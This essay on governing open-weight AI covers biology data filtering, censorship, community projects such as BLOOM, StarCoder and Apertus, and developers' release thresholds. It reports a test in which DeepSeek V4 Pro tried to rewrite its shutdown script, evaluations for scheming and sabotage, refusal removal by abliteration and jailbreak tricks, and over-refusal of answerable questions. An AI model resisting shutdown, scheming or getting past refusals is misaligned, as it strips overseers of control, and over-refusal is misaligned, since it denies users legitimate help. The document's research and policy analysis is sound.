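Subject experts know most about the hazard. *BioTIER* (Marshall, Medeiros et al., 2026) is the most careful recent attempt to define it. Fifteen specialists with doctorates wrote 542 questions and sorted them into three sets. The first has 249 questions on topics that could contribute to a catastrophe, such as evading the checks that companies make before selling custom DNA. The paper recommends removing this material from training data. The second has 149 questions on research with both medical uses and potential for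 misuse, which models should answer for verified scientists. The remaining 144 are about ordinary biology or harmless aspects of risky subjects, and models should answer them for everyone.

Each question needed the agreement of three reviewers, yet Marshall and colleagues acknowledge that the sorting involved subjective judgment. Expertise in viruses doesn't determine how much medical progress is worth giving up for a small reduction in risk. The experts are also a small, overlapping group. Jassi Pannu and Tina Hernandez-Boussard, who worked on Evo 2, helped write the data-levels proposal, as did Aaron Maiwald and Oliver Crook, who worked on the protein-filtering study. Another member of that study's team helped create WMDP. This overlap is understandable in a young field, but the experts may share blind spots as a result.

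Developers know their own data best and have to run the filter no matter who designs it. But when they decide alone, they disagree widely about what is dangerous. Marshall and colleagues tested 52 models from 10 developers. On the two sets of questions that models should refuse to answer for the general public, refusal rates ranged from 5.6 percent for DeepSeek-V3.1 to 96.4 percent for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6. Only 10 of the 398 questions were consistently refused by every model. Claude Sonnet 4.6 also declined almost a quarter of the questions it should have answered, mostly ones close to the boundary with those it should refuse. Refusing a question is different from never having learned the answer, but the same companies decide what a model refuses and what it learns.

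Developers can revise a hosted model's rules quickly. When Marshall and colleagues retested four models after a few weeks, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro refused 73.5 percent of the risky questions, up from 45.5 percent, while OpenAI's GPT-5.5 refused 52.3 percent, down from 67.2 percent. Developers can't revise published weights this way. If a developer removes too much biology from an open-weight model, users have to wait for the next model or teach this one the missing subject themselves. They can complain, but they can't vote the developer out or make it explain its decision.

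Researchers who lose a tool because of a filter can see harms that other people miss. A vaccine designer, for example, knows whether a missing family of viruses is a minor inconvenience or ends a project. These researchers should be able to challenge a filter, but they should not judge it alone, because they benefit directly from access and bear only a small part of the risk. Their objections are most useful when they are specific, for example that a filter for weapons research has removed papers on a childhood vaccine.

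A government can bind every developer in its territory, use secret intelligence about threats and give people a right of appeal. In a democracy, voters and courts can hold it accountable. The US list of select agents is a modest precedent for revising such rules, since the law requires officials to review it at least every two years. But two years is a long time in AI, and one government's list would apply poorly to a model that people download worldwide. Governments also have political reasons to hide information.

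### Asking the public

Members of the public rarely know which laboratory methods are dangerous, but they have a strong claim to decide how much risk to accept, since they would bear most of it. The best-known attempt to involve them in writing an AI model's rules is Collective Constitutional AI, run in 2023 by Anthropic and a nonprofit, the Collective Intelligence Project. They invited about 1,000 Americans to propose rules for a chatbot and vote on one another's suggestions, which produced 1,127 statements and 38,252 votes. The organizers removed duplicates and unsuitable statements, turned the most widely supported of the rest into a list of principles, and trained a small model on it.

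The public's principles overlapped by about half with the ones Anthropic had written, and put more emphasis on objectivity and on access for people with disabilities. The resulting model was as good at language and mathematics as one trained on Anthropic's principles and showed less social bias on a standard test. Voters fell into two groups with different opinions, though the groups agreed on most statements. In 2025 OpenAI ran a similar exercise, asking more than 1,000 people in various countries to judge its models' answers. The participants mostly agreed with the company's published rules, and OpenAI changed some of the rules where they did not.

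These exercises show that ordinary people can produce usable rules at a modest cost, but not that they can design a filter. Both were about how a model should behave, which anyone can judge by reading its answers, rather than what it should never learn. The companies also chose the questions and decided what to do with the results.

A public panel could usefully decide the narrower question of how many harmless papers to give up to keep one dangerous paper out. It could first hear from virologists and biosecurity specialists, and its answer would replace the 99-to-1 ratio implied by the *Deep Ignorance* cutoff. Experts could then classify the papers, developers could run the filter and report its error rates, and an independent board could hear objections from researchers. Bloomfield and colleagues' proposal already includes most of these roles but gives ordinary members of the public no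 seat on the board.

### The same methods serve censors

Ball and Hackemann (2026) argue in *Position*, a paper for the machine-learning conference ICML, that researchers who make models safer are unintentionally making tools for censorship. The methods are not limited to good purposes. For example, a classifier that finds papers on toxins can be retrained to find articles about a protest. How the methods are used depends on who defines harm, and Ball and Hackemann worry most about governments and the large companies that train models.

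The main evidence comes from China. Rules that took effect in August 2023 require AI services to reflect "socialist core values" and forbid content that threatens national unity or the government's authority. The country's internet regulator reportedly has companies prepare 20,000 to 70,000 questions to test whether their models answer safely, as well as 5,000 to 10,000 questions that the models must refuse. About half of the questions to be refused concern political ideology and criticism of the Communist Party. Chinese chatbots such as DeepSeek's and Baidu's decline to discuss the 1989 Tiananmen Square massacre.

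Censorship also reaches the training data. Ball and Hackemann cite a 2024 *Financial Times* report that Chinese companies begin by removing problematic information and compiling a list of forbidden keywords, which is close to the first stage of the filtering method in *Deep Ignorance*. The Communist Party's newspaper, the *People's Daily*, has compiled approved text for training models. One unintended effect of censorship is that Western models give somewhat censored answers when people write to them in simplified Chinese, because the Chinese text available online has already been through the government's controls.

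There is stronger evidence that Chinese models refuse political questions than that companies filtered their training data. Anyone can test for refusals by asking DeepSeek's chatbot about Tiananmen, but Ball and Hackemann give no measurements of how much political text Chinese companies removed before training or how much knowledge their models lost as a result. They also acknowledge that a government can ban foreign models, as China has done, so it hardly needs safety research to control information. Better filters could still help it, because a crude keyword list damages a model's general usefulness, while a precise filter could remove one event and leave the rest of the country's history intact.

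Tamper resistance makes the problem worse, because any improvement that makes it harder to restore virology knowledge to a model could also make it harder to restore suppressed history. In February 2025 the American company Perplexity fine-tuned DeepSeek's open model R1 to answer questions about roughly 300 topics that China censors. It could do this cheaply because R1 had already learned about many of those topics before it learned to avoid them. If DeepSeek had kept them out of the training data, Perplexity would have had to supply the missing facts as well. Famous events would be difficult to filter out completely because so many documents mention them, but a local protest that only a few websites covered would be much easier to remove.

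### Can rules keep a filter from becoming censorship?

Supporters of filtering can reply that they want to remove very little. Marshall and colleagues describe the dangerous material as a tiny fraction of biology, and Bloomfield and colleagues would leave most data unrestricted. A narrow scope limits the damage if the people in charge make a mistake or abuse their position. But it doesn't distinguish safety from censorship, since a censor may also want to remove very little, such as the record of a single massacre. The kind of knowledge matters more than the amount, because facts about a government's crimes help everyone judge that government, while detailed instructions for making a virus more contagious help a few people act.

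Ball and Hackemann count a restriction as misuse if it violates internationally recognized human rights or serves a few powerful actors at users' expense. Under the more detailed test in international human rights law, a restriction on information must have a clear basis in law, pursue a legitimate aim such as public health or national security, and go no further than necessary. A ban on teaching models a few methods for enhancing pathogens could pass this test, but a ban on criticizing the ruling party could not, even if the government justified it as national security. Someone independent has to apply the test, because governments seldom admit that their restrictions fail it.

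Published criteria help if they are specific. China's rules are public, but "socialist core values" can mean whatever an official wants. "Viruses that infect eukaryotes" is specific enough that a biologist could check whether Evo 2's developers had applied it correctly. A community should therefore be suspicious of any category if an outsider couldn't tell from its description what belongs in it.

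A right of appeal would protect researchers from honest mistakes as well as abuse. But developers filter data before training, so a successful appeal against a finished model comes too late to change it. Appeals would work better if developers published the categories they propose to filter months before training. The removable modules that Roland and colleagues tested would also help, since a developer could give the virology module to a laboratory that won its appeal. Bloomfield and colleagues avoid much of the problem by grading data, because a provider can release a dataset as soon as a scientist wins an appeal.

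Ball and Hackemann place much of their hope in users being able to choose among models. If one company hides something, users can ask another company's model, just as readers can compare newspapers. This is the best protection against political censorship, but it conflicts with limiting dangerous knowledge. Marshall and colleagues found that DeepSeek-V3.1 alone gave substantive answers to 379 of the 398 questions that models should refuse, although they didn't check whether the answers were correct. For someone seeking such answers, it hardly matters how strict other models are. Marshall and colleagues therefore want all leading developers to adopt the same minimum boundary.

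A community can partly reconcile the two aims by agreeing on a very short common list of what models should not know and leaving everything else to individual developers. Users could then choose among models that differ in what they cover on history, politics and most of science, but all of the models would leave out methods for causing a pandemic. The safety of this arrangement would depend on the procedure for adding to the list. Requiring any addition to have support from developers in several rival countries would make political additions unlikely, since American and Chinese companies would rarely want to hide the same embarrassing facts. It would also make the list slow to change, and the list might omit real dangers.

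### Should the list be public?

People can challenge a filter only if they know what it removes, but an attacker can learn what to look for from a detailed list of dangerous knowledge. If the list is secret, a developer could hide political censorship, commercial motives or incompetence behind a claim of safety.

O'Brien and colleagues used a harmless stand-in for dangerous biology and published their code and models, but they still withheld the filtered training data "in an abundance of caution". Marshall and colleagues had more sensitive material and disclosed less. They share their questions only with organizations that have a record in AI safety research. Most of the 52 models always answered questions about one high-risk topic, which Marshall and colleagues identify only by a code. Developers need to know about this gap, but naming the topic publicly would direct attackers to it.

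How much a disclosure helps an attacker depends on its detail. Announcing that a model has learned nothing about human viruses reveals almost nothing, since everyone knows that some human viruses are dangerous and the US government has published its select agents list for years. A list of thousands of technical terms is more informative, though a trained virologist would know most of them. Publishing the removed documents is the most dangerous, because it gives attackers a ready-made collection for restoring the missing knowledge.

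A developer could therefore publish the categories it removed, the share of the data they made up, and how often the filter made each kind of mistake, while keeping the documents private. A plant scientist could then object to a listed category, but no one could tell from the list whether the developer had also removed a category it didn't disclose. With open weights, outsiders can question the model to look for suspicious gaps. But they can't easily tell whether it lacks information about an event because someone removed the articles or because the training data contained too few of them, especially if the developer publishes no training data.

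To check for hidden categories, someone must inspect the full list in confidence. Ball and Hackemann recommend giving independent auditors access to training methods and data, and note that the European Union already requires developers to disclose some of this to regulators. The choice of auditor would matter a great deal where the government is the censor. Elsewhere, a community could appoint two auditors with opposing concerns, such as a biosecurity group and a virologists' society, and let either publish an objection without revealing the disputed entry.

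## What have community-run model projects limited so far?

Public universities and large groups of volunteers have built several language models. The builders had to agree on whose data to use, what to forbid and when to publish, so these projects are the best evidence of which limits a community will set on its own models. The builders took great care over consent and how people would use the models. Of the three best-documented projects, only the most recent also had a review that could have stopped a release because of what the model could do.

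### Ostrom's conditions for managing a shared resource

In 1968 the ecologist Garrett Hardin argued that herders who share a pasture will ruin it, because each gains the full value of an extra animal while all of them share the damage. He concluded that only private ownership or outside coercion could save the pasture. The political scientist Elinor Ostrom showed in *Governing the Commons* (1990) that Hardin's argument describes a pasture without rules. Many communities had managed pastures, fisheries and irrigation systems for centuries under rules they made themselves. In the Swiss village of Törbel, for example, a rule dating from 1517 let nobody send more cows to the shared summer pasture than they could feed over the winter. A local official fined people who broke the rule and kept half the money.

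Ostrom identified eight conditions that long-lasting arrangements tend to meet. Garrido-Merchán (2026) applies them to AI in *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence*, looking for cases where a defined community pools data, computing power, models or another resource and sets its own rules for access, contributions and benefits. The table lists the conditions, with examples of what each might mean for an open-weight model.

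| Condition | What it requires | Possible example for a model |
|---|---|---|
| Clear boundaries | People know what the shared resource is and who may use it | A list of members and of the weights and data they govern |
| Rules that fit local conditions | Limits on use suit the resource and match what members contribute | Companies that profit from the model help pay for its tests |
| Collective choice | Most people affected by the rules can help change them | Programmers vote on how the project uses their code |
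| Monitoring | Those who check the resource and its users answer to the users | Outside testers report to all members |
| Graduated sanctions | Penalties grow with the seriousness of the offense | A warning first, then no access to new versions |
| Conflict resolution | Members can settle disputes quickly and cheaply | A panel hears objections to a data filter |
| Right to organize | Governments accept the community's right to make rules | Courts recognize the project's foundation or license |
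| Nested groups | Large systems divide decisions among smaller groups | Working groups settle technical questions and refer disputes upward |

Garrido-Merchán argues that a shared model has something in common with a shared pasture. Copying a model doesn't use it up, but the work around it, such as documenting it, hosting it and defending its license, can run short if people take without contributing.

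That reply makes sense for maintenance, but it doesn't help much with dangerous abilities. Herders have a strong reason to stop a rule-breaker because he harms them, whereas someone who uses a model to attack a hospital harms people outside the project. The boundary also disappears when the project publishes the weights, since anyone can take a copy without joining. Ostrom's conditions are therefore more useful for judging how a community decides to publish a model than for governing what happens afterward.

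### BLOOM and its license

Garrido-Merchán's main example of a model governed in this way is BLOOM, a 176-billion-parameter language model that handles dozens of languages. It came from BigScience, a research collaboration that ran from May 2021 to July 2022. The project began with discussions between Hugging Face and the organizations behind Jean Zay, a French public supercomputer, and with a grant of computing time on that machine. Its founders wanted people outside the richest American companies to help shape a large model. *A Cartography of Open Collaboration in Open Source AI* (2025), a study of 14 open model projects, credits BigScience with pioneering rules and licenses that others could use.

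More than 1,200 people registered for BigScience. Akiki, Pistilli and colleagues (2022), in *BigScience*, could trace direct contributions to the published work from 365 of them, and found that the contributors lived in at least 38 countries. Participants formed 30 working groups, on subjects from engineering to law, and made decisions by consensus. Before going ahead, a group had to address the concerns of anyone directly affected by the decision or with relevant expertise.

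Consensus was often too slow for a project with a fixed period of supercomputer time. When a deadline approached, Hugging Face often assigned staff or other resources to solve the problem. Akiki and colleagues, several of whom worked at Hugging Face, doubt that the project would have achieved as much without this help. So the participants had a real say, but they relied heavily on one company to turn their discussions into a finished model.

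Volunteers developed BigScience's ethical charter by discussing the project's values in meetings every two weeks and in written comments between meetings. Few other participants joined in until there was a first draft. Experts in ethics and law made the final revisions, and the participants adopted the latest version through a questionnaire. The questionnaire reached people who had no time for long discussions, but it gave them less room to object to particular points. The charter commits the project to values including inclusivity, openness and responsibility. It leaves the details of acceptable use to the license and the model card, which describes what the model can do and where it fails.

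*Stronger Together* (Pistilli, Jernite and colleagues, 2023) explains why BigScience needed a charter, a license and a model card. A charter is hard to enforce by itself, so the license turns some of the charter's values into legal terms. The model card describes the model's weaknesses, which helps the license's drafters decide what to forbid. For example, if a model often states falsehoods confidently, they have a reason to forbid its use for medical advice.

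BigScience's (2022) license for BLOOM lets anyone use, alter and share the model for free, except for a list of forbidden purposes. These include exploiting children, spreading falsehoods to harm others, impersonating people, giving medical advice and predicting whether someone will commit a crime. Anyone who passes the model on must impose the same restrictions on the next user. The list forbids illegal uses in general, which would cover most attacks, but it doesn't mention weapons or hacking.

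Even a carefully discussed list of restrictions can restrict uses its drafters did not mean to include. In *Community feedback on the BLOOM Responsible AI License*, a BigScience member posting as yjernite explained that the terms came out of several conversations among participants, and invited comments. One researcher objected to the rule that users must disclose machine-written text. The researcher worked on hiding messages in ordinary-looking sentences, which could one day help people evade censorship, and labeling the sentences as machine-written would defeat the purpose. BigScience promised to discuss the objection, but the license was already in force.

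It is unclear who could have stopped BLOOM's release. Participants could raise concerns, but no one had a formal veto, and there was no test for dangerous abilities. The supercomputer's operators could presumably have withdrawn its computing time, and Hugging Face could have refused to host the weights. Neither had much reason to, since *BLOOM* (2022), the paper introducing the model, gives public release as the project's goal. Akiki and colleagues list visibility, job opportunities and co-authorship among the volunteers' reasons for taking part. The volunteers therefore stood to gain from publication, and a vote limited to them would probably have favored release.

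### How programmers could remove their code from StarCoder's training data

BigCode, a successor to BigScience, applied the same approach to models that write computer programs. Hugging Face and the software company ServiceNow led the project, which published StarCoder, a model with 15.5 billion parameters, in May 2023. *The BigCode Project Governance Card* (Hughes, de Vries and colleagues, 2023) describes who made the project's decisions and how.

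BigCode had clearer rules than BigScience about who could join. Applicants needed a professional research background and time to contribute, and by May 2023 there were 675 participants in 62 countries. They worked in groups open to any member, and ordinary members could influence almost any decision. If members could not agree, the group's leader tried to settle the matter, and a steering committee had the final say. ServiceNow and Hugging Face, which also supplied the computers, each provided one of the committee's two heads, so the two companies had the last word on disputes.

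The project's most original limit was on its training data. BigCode collected about 102 terabytes of files from GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. It removed duplicates, very large files and code without a permissive license, one that lets others reuse the work with few conditions. The remaining 6.4 terabytes became a dataset called The Stack. But many programmers had chosen their licenses before anyone trained large models on code, so BigCode decided that a permissive license was not enough to establish consent.

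In November 2022 BigCode introduced a tool called "Am I in The Stack". A programmer could enter a GitHub username, see which of their projects were in the dataset and ask BigCode to remove them. The request took two clicks for anyone already logged in to GitHub. The system checked that the request came from the account that owned the code, and BigCode then left the code out of the next version.

Forty-four people opted out in the roughly three months they had before BigCode prepared the data for StarCoder. Some thought the project should have asked permission first, or that it was unfair to use their work without paying. Others worried about legal liability, had left personal information in their code, or thought the code was too poor to learn from.

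Programmers who didn't opt out didn't necessarily agree to the use of their code, since many had probably never heard of The Stack. BigCode's members also interviewed and held workshops with 50 people. None wanted to opt out, and most were neutral or positive about the use of their code. But the participants came mainly from North America and Europe, through a British research institute and events about open data and digital rights, so they were unusually well informed. The clearest finding was that people liked being able to opt out even when they didn't intend to.

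Opting out also had limited effect. Anyone can legally copy permissively licensed code, so removing a programmer's own project might leave copies elsewhere in the dataset. People had downloaded The Stack about 50,200 times by May 2023. Its terms required them to switch to the latest usable version, but switching would not change a model already trained on an earlier one. A programmer who discovered the opt-out tool a week after StarCoder's training began could keep their code out of only later models.

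BigCode took a stricter approach to personal information. To find names, passwords and similar details in the code, it paid 1,399 people in 35 countries to label examples, then trained a program to detect them. Before training StarCoder, it masked what the program found. The labeled examples would have been useful to a thief, so BigCode shared them only with researchers it approved individually.

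Hughes and colleagues also list software security among the project's main concerns, because a model that writes code might help someone write malware. BigCode let people report malicious code in The Stack for removal, but it responded mainly by restricting how people could use its models. According to BigCode's *CodeML OpenRAIL-M 0.1*, which explains the license for its first model, most of the forbidden uses followed BigScience's list. BigCode added some specific to code, such as generating malware. The governance card gives no sign that BigCode set a limit on StarCoder's hacking ability.

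BigCode's target for general programming ability was a minimum. The project wanted to match Codex, a model that OpenAI offered only through an API, and StarCoder did as well as or better than an OpenAI model from that family. The steering committee could presumably have postponed publication, but the programmers whose code was in the dataset could not have done so, even if all of them had opted out on the day the weights appeared.

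### Apertus: public data and a review before release

Two Swiss universities, ETH Zurich and EPFL, developed Apertus with the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre and released the first version in September 2025. Version 1.5, published in October 2026, can also interpret images and sound, and comes with either 8 billion or 70 billion parameters. More than a hundred people from several institutions contributed, but they are a community of publicly funded researchers rather than an open association like BigScience. Users and outside contributors can report problems but have no procedure for voting on a release.

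The Apertus project publishes its training data as well as its weights. According to *Apertus v1.5 Technical Report* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026), it uses only publicly available datasets and documents the source and license of each. It excludes paywalled material and anything licensed only for research or noncommercial use, and it filters personal information and toxic language out of the text.

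Website owners can keep their pages out of Apertus's training data through robots.txt, a file that tells automated programs which pages not to collect. The project applies these requests retroactively, so it also removes copies of a site that other organizations collected before the owner opted out.

Apertus, like The Stack, treats the absence of an opt-out as consent, and this choice greatly affects how much data it keeps. For MINT-1T, a large collection of web pages and images, the team considered keeping only websites that appeared in its database of robots.txt files, which would have discarded about 96 percent of the collection. Removing only the sites known to have opted out discarded about 2 percent. The team could not check some other image collections for opt-outs because they don't record the page on which each image appeared.

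The project also publishes a charter of the principles it trains its models to follow. Anyone who disagrees with a principle can change it and retrain the model. This makes the developers' values easier to challenge, but people who download the model don't have to keep them.

Users must agree to an acceptable-use policy before downloading the finished models from Hugging Face. The site records each agreement, which also lets the team send updates to people running the model. The weights carry the Apache 2.0 license, a standard software license that allows almost any use, including sharing copies, so someone who gets the model from another user may never see the policy. BLOOM's license at least requires users who share the model to pass on its restrictions, although Responsible AI Licenses' *BigScience Open RAIL-M License* acknowledges that restrictions on paper may not prevent misuse.

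Unlike BLOOM and StarCoder, Apertus 1.5 had to pass a review that could have blocked its release. Xu and colleagues state that a single risk could be enough to block it if that risk was both likely and severe. Because people who download a model can remove its refusals, the team removed them before testing, using abliteration, which edits out the internal pattern that leads a model to refuse. The reviewers then tried to get the model to help with subjects including weapons, military techniques and child sexual abuse, in English, German, French, Italian and Serbian.

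They also gave early access to outside specialists. The security company Orange Cyberdefense Switzerland tested the models' hacking skills, and a Swiss defense research center evaluated their overall risk. Spiez Laboratory, a federal institute for protection against nuclear, biological and chemical threats, received the models to test them for weapons knowledge. The project's head of safety and security then made a recommendation to inform the decision on publishing them. Xu and colleagues don't identify who made that decision.

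The team tested the marginal risk of a moderately skilled attacker using Apertus to build a weapon at home. With its refusals removed, the model produced realistic-looking recipes, but none contained enough information to follow without other help, and none added anything to what was already on the web. The team left out making biological weapons because they require specialized equipment, and nuclear weapons because the parts are hard to obtain. It considered those tests important for the most capable models but not a priority for one of this size.

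Orange Cyberdefense found the Apertus models of limited use for attacks, well behind other common open-weight models. They could not reliably produce output in the exact formats that an automated attack requires. The review did find some faults, such as the models' failure to correct harmful health advice in Serbian, though they corrected it in every other language tested. The reviewers allowed the release anyway because Apertus did better than other commonly used open-weight models.

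Removing refusals was a sensible way to test an open-weight model, but fine-tuning it on papers about a dangerous subject, as a determined user could, would have been a harder test. Xu and colleagues describe no attempt to do this, so the review gives better evidence about the knowledge Apertus contained at release than about what someone could add later.

### Did any of the projects set a release threshold?

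BigScience and BigCode described no release threshold, meaning a stated level of capability or risk at which the conditions for publishing a model change. Their rules protected people whose work or personal information went into the models, and forbade some harmful uses after publication. A programmer could opt out of The Stack, but a hospital worried about hacking had no comparable protection.

Apertus is a partial exception. Its reviewers could block a release, and they examined what the model could do rather than relying on its refusals. But the project keeps its criteria secret because a detailed account of what would make a model useful for attacks could help attackers. This is a good reason to withhold the test questions, but a weaker one to withhold the score that would block a release, since knowing that score would be little help in building a weapon. Outsiders can ask for the review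 report, but without knowing the score they can't hold the project to it or tell whether the reviewers would apply the same standard to a stronger Apertus in 2027.

The project also did not try to keep dangerous knowledge out of Apertus. The team tracked such knowledge with the WMDP questions but chose not to try to lower the score, because the questions also partly measure general ability. The larger model's score rose from 54.9 percent in version 1.0 to 56.7 percent in version 1.5, slightly below the 57.1 percent of Meta's Llama 3.3, which is the same size. EleutherAI did try to limit dangerous knowledge in *Deep Ignorance*, but as an experiment, not as a condition for publishing models.

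### Were the models too weak to need one?

Supporters of these projects can reply that a threshold would have made no difference. StarCoder roughly matched a model that OpenAI already sold access to, and nobody has shown that BLOOM helped anyone carry out a serious attack. WMDP did not come out until 2024, so in 2022 a volunteer project would have had to invent its own test for an ability its model probably lacked. For Apertus, direct evidence supports this reply. Xu and colleagues write that the main defense against malicious use is "capability limitations, rather than alignment". In one test, the smaller model complied with only 1.3 percent of direct harmful requests but 31.5 percent of those that used human-written tricks to get around its refusals, so its limited ability protects against misuse more than its refusals do.

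The reply is less convincing as a defense of how BigScience made its decision. BLOOM had about as many parameters as GPT-3, which OpenAI had kept behind an API partly so that it could cut off people who misused it. OpenAI had also delayed releasing GPT-2, which was less than one-hundredth the size of BLOOM. People in 2022 could reasonably disagree about whether BLOOM was dangerous, and its weakness is much easier to see now. A project that assumes its model is harmless finds out whether it was right only after publishing.

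The best time to agree on a threshold is also while a project's models are weak. If the threshold is well above what the current model can do, nobody loses anything, and members can discuss the level without knowing whose work it might eventually stop. Once a strong model is finished, the volunteers want their papers and the institutions want something to show for their money. The Apertus 1.5 project was allocated 9 million hours of processor time on its supercomputer, and refusing to publish the result would have been hard to explain to the public institutions that paid for it.

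So far, lack of computing power has limited community projects more than any rule of their own. The larger Apertus model has one-fortieth as many parameters as Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, and the strongest open-weight models all come from companies. None of the three projects has had to decide whether to withhold a finished model because it was too capable.

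## What do developers' own release thresholds measure?

Companies whose models are much stronger than the community projects' must decide at every release whether to withhold the model, and some have published rules for deciding. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, a master's project at Tsinghua University, describes these rules as usually taking the form of if-then commitments, under which the company must add safeguards or restrict access if a model reaches a stated level of ability in a risk area. In 2026, DeepSeek and the American startup Thinking Machines both explained that they decide whether to publish weights mainly by comparing a new model with models that other developers have already released. This comparison measures how much a release would increase risk, and only indirectly how high the risk would then be.

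### DeepSeek's three levels

DeepSeek's policy of December 3, 2026 is a 12-page summary of internal rules. It covers four risks: cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons, harmful manipulation, and loss of control. Manipulation means persuading or deceiving large numbers of people, or swaying a few very influential ones. Loss of control means people can no longer reliably steer, modify or shut down a model, for example because it copies itself or resists changes to its goals (赵, 2026, *DeepSeek为开源划分“门槛”*).

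The company decides separately whether to offer a model through its website and API and whether to publish the weights, so it could approve one and not the other. In both cases, its evaluators assess what the model can do, whether it tends to do it, and whether the safeguards available for that kind of release reduce the risk enough. The company tests models it may release openly with its server filters off.

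Those filters can make a large difference. In November 2026 the safety organization Concordia AI published an assessment of DeepSeek's V4 Pro model. According to ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026), the model tried to rewrite its shutdown script 12 percent of the time with the filters on and 40 percent with them off. A test of the hosted service alone would have found only the lower rate.

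Switching off the filters is still a milder test than fine-tuning a model to do harm, and press accounts of the policy don't mention any requirement to fine-tune. Liu reports that DeepSeek distinguishes a model that can deceive people from one that can and is inclined to. This distinction makes sense for a hosted service, but it is less useful for a downloadable model because someone with the weights can train the inclination into it.

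DeepSeek uses the test results to place a model at one of three levels. *刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！不是所有模型都能开源* (程, 2026) gives the fullest account of the conditions.

| Level | The model's ability in a risk area | What DeepSeek requires before publishing the weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open-weight model | The standard safety tests |
| L2 | At or above the strongest open-weight model, but below the frontier | An analysis against the company's red lines, strict safeguards (preferably ones that survive a download), consideration of staged release, and committee approval |
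| L3 | At or above the frontier | A red-line analysis that shows a documented safety margin, and committee approval |

According to TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026), DeepSeek grades each risk area separately and ignores the model's overall ranking. A model that was mediocre at most things could therefore reach L3 through its hacking ability alone. If the company judges the remaining risk unacceptable, it can postpone the release, publish a different version or remove the dangerous ability.

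The committee has at least seven members, including a chair and two vice chairs, from management and the safety, legal, policy, model, product and operations teams. ChinaTechNews reports that DeepSeek keeps the people who evaluate models separate from those who manage releases. That should make it harder for a release team with a deadline to influence the evaluation results. But the committee includes product staff, who have an interest in a release, and it has no permanent outside member.

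### How wide is a safety margin?

Only the red lines in the scheme stay the same when another company publishes a model. DeepSeek takes them from version 2.0 of a framework by Concordia AI and the Shanghai AI Laboratory, according to *DeepSeek首次写明什么情况不开源* (2026), an article from the Shanghai news site Guancha (观察者网). The framework has five kinds of red line for the four risk areas, defined by the setting in which a model runs, the source of the threat and the abilities that would make the harm possible.

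A red line of this kind describes a situation rather than a test score, so someone has to judge how far a model is from it. ChinaTechNews notes that DeepSeek relies on expert judgment instead of fixed numbers and has not committed to publishing its full analysis for the most capable models. The company would have to state in each model card that it had completed the assessment, summarize the results and give its reasons for the release. A reader might therefore learn that an L3 model had a safety margin but not how wide it was.

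The policy may also no longer be in force. On December 4, a day after DeepSeek published it, 观察者网 noticed that the document had disappeared from the company's website and reported its contents from copies that users had saved. Many developers had read the policy as a sign that DeepSeek might stop publishing weights, although its opening lines say the opposite. That weekend, ChinaTechNews still described the policy as current without mentioning the removal, and the press had not yet reported any explanation from DeepSeek. The company may have been correcting a mistake or reconsidering the policy. For now, the document is good evidence of what DeepSeek considered reasonable on December 3, but weaker evidence of what it will do with its next model.

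### How Thinking Machines assessed Inkling

Thinking Machines published the weights of its first model, Inkling, on July 15, 2026. On July 31, its paper *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026) described how the company had assessed Inkling and a smaller version, Inkling-Small.

The company ran three groups of its own tests. The first covered hacking and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and measured what the models knew and whether they could use it in realistic settings. The second covered direct requests for harmful content and misuse of the models as agents with access to tools. The third paired harmful requests with similar-looking harmless ones, in 17 languages and in text, images and audio. In all three groups, the models did about as well as other open-weight models.

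Four outside organizations also tested Inkling before its release. Scale AI looked for violations of the company's rules for the model. Handshake AI examined how the model treated vulnerable users, such as children and people at risk of suicide. FAR.AI tried to get it to reveal dangerous knowledge of weapons and hacking. Apollo Research looked for signs that it would scheme, sabotage its work or behave differently when it recognized a test.

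Thinking Machines then fine-tuned the model to find out how dangerous someone else could make it, following the approach in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks*, OpenAI's study of its gpt-oss models before their release in August 2025. OpenAI trained gpt-oss on tasks related to creating biological threats, with access to a web browser, and on hacking competitions in which a player breaks into a system to find hidden text. Inkling's assessment therefore came closer than DeepSeek's filter-free test to what a capable attacker would do.

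From this evidence, Thinking Machines concluded that publishing Inkling was unlikely to add material risk beyond what existing open-weight models already posed, but it didn't say how much added risk would be material. OpenAI's release of gpt-oss shows that this is a matter of judgment. Zhang reports that the larger gpt-oss model scored only 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's best closed model on a test of practical laboratory knowledge, and that other leading open models did about as well. The study concluded that publishing gpt-oss could add new biological capabilities. OpenAI published it anyway, so the company must have considered the addition acceptable.

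Thinking Machines recognized that matching existing models is not enough, and also asked whether Inkling's ability to handle images and sound, or the ease of customizing and using it, would make harmful abilities more accessible. DeepSeek's levels are based on comparing ability, so they could fail to account for a model that is weaker than the best open one but much cheaper. In AISI's hacking tests, for example, one long run with GLM-5.2 cost about as much as 38 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. Suppose an expensive model succeeds in 20 percent of attempts and a cheap one in only 2 percent. If attempts are independent, 38 attempts with the cheap model have a 54 percent chance of at least one success (1 − 0.98^38). In practice, a model may fail every time for the same reason, which would make repetition less useful. But under L1, the cheap model could be released without anyone having to consider whether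 repeated attempts make up for its lower ability.

### Small steps and a rising baseline

A test of added risk can pass every release in a series even when the releases together add a large risk. Suppose that a cyberattack takes ten steps in a row, and that the best open-weight model completes each step 60 percent of the time. If the steps are independent, it completes the whole attack 0.6^10, or about 0.6 percent, of the time. Suppose also that developers test models on single steps and consider an improvement of less than five points immaterial. If nine developers then publish models one after another, each four points better than the last, every model passes the test. The ninth completes each step 96 percent of the time and, if the steps are still independent, the whole attack about 66 percent of the time.

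| Release | Success on one step | Improvement on the previous best | Success on the whole attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 60% | – | 0.6% |
| First | 64% | 4 points | 1.2% |
| Third | 72% | 4 points | 3.7% |
| Fifth | 80% | 4 points | 10.7% |
| Seventh | 88% | 4 points | 27.9% |
| Ninth | 96% | 4 points | 66.5% |

All nine models pass. Each developer can truthfully say that its model is only slightly better than one that people could already download, yet the chance of a complete attack has risen from about one in 165 to two in three. The International AI Safety Report 2026, a review by more than 100 experts, also notes that small increases in risk can add up to a large one when each release is judged only by the risk it adds.

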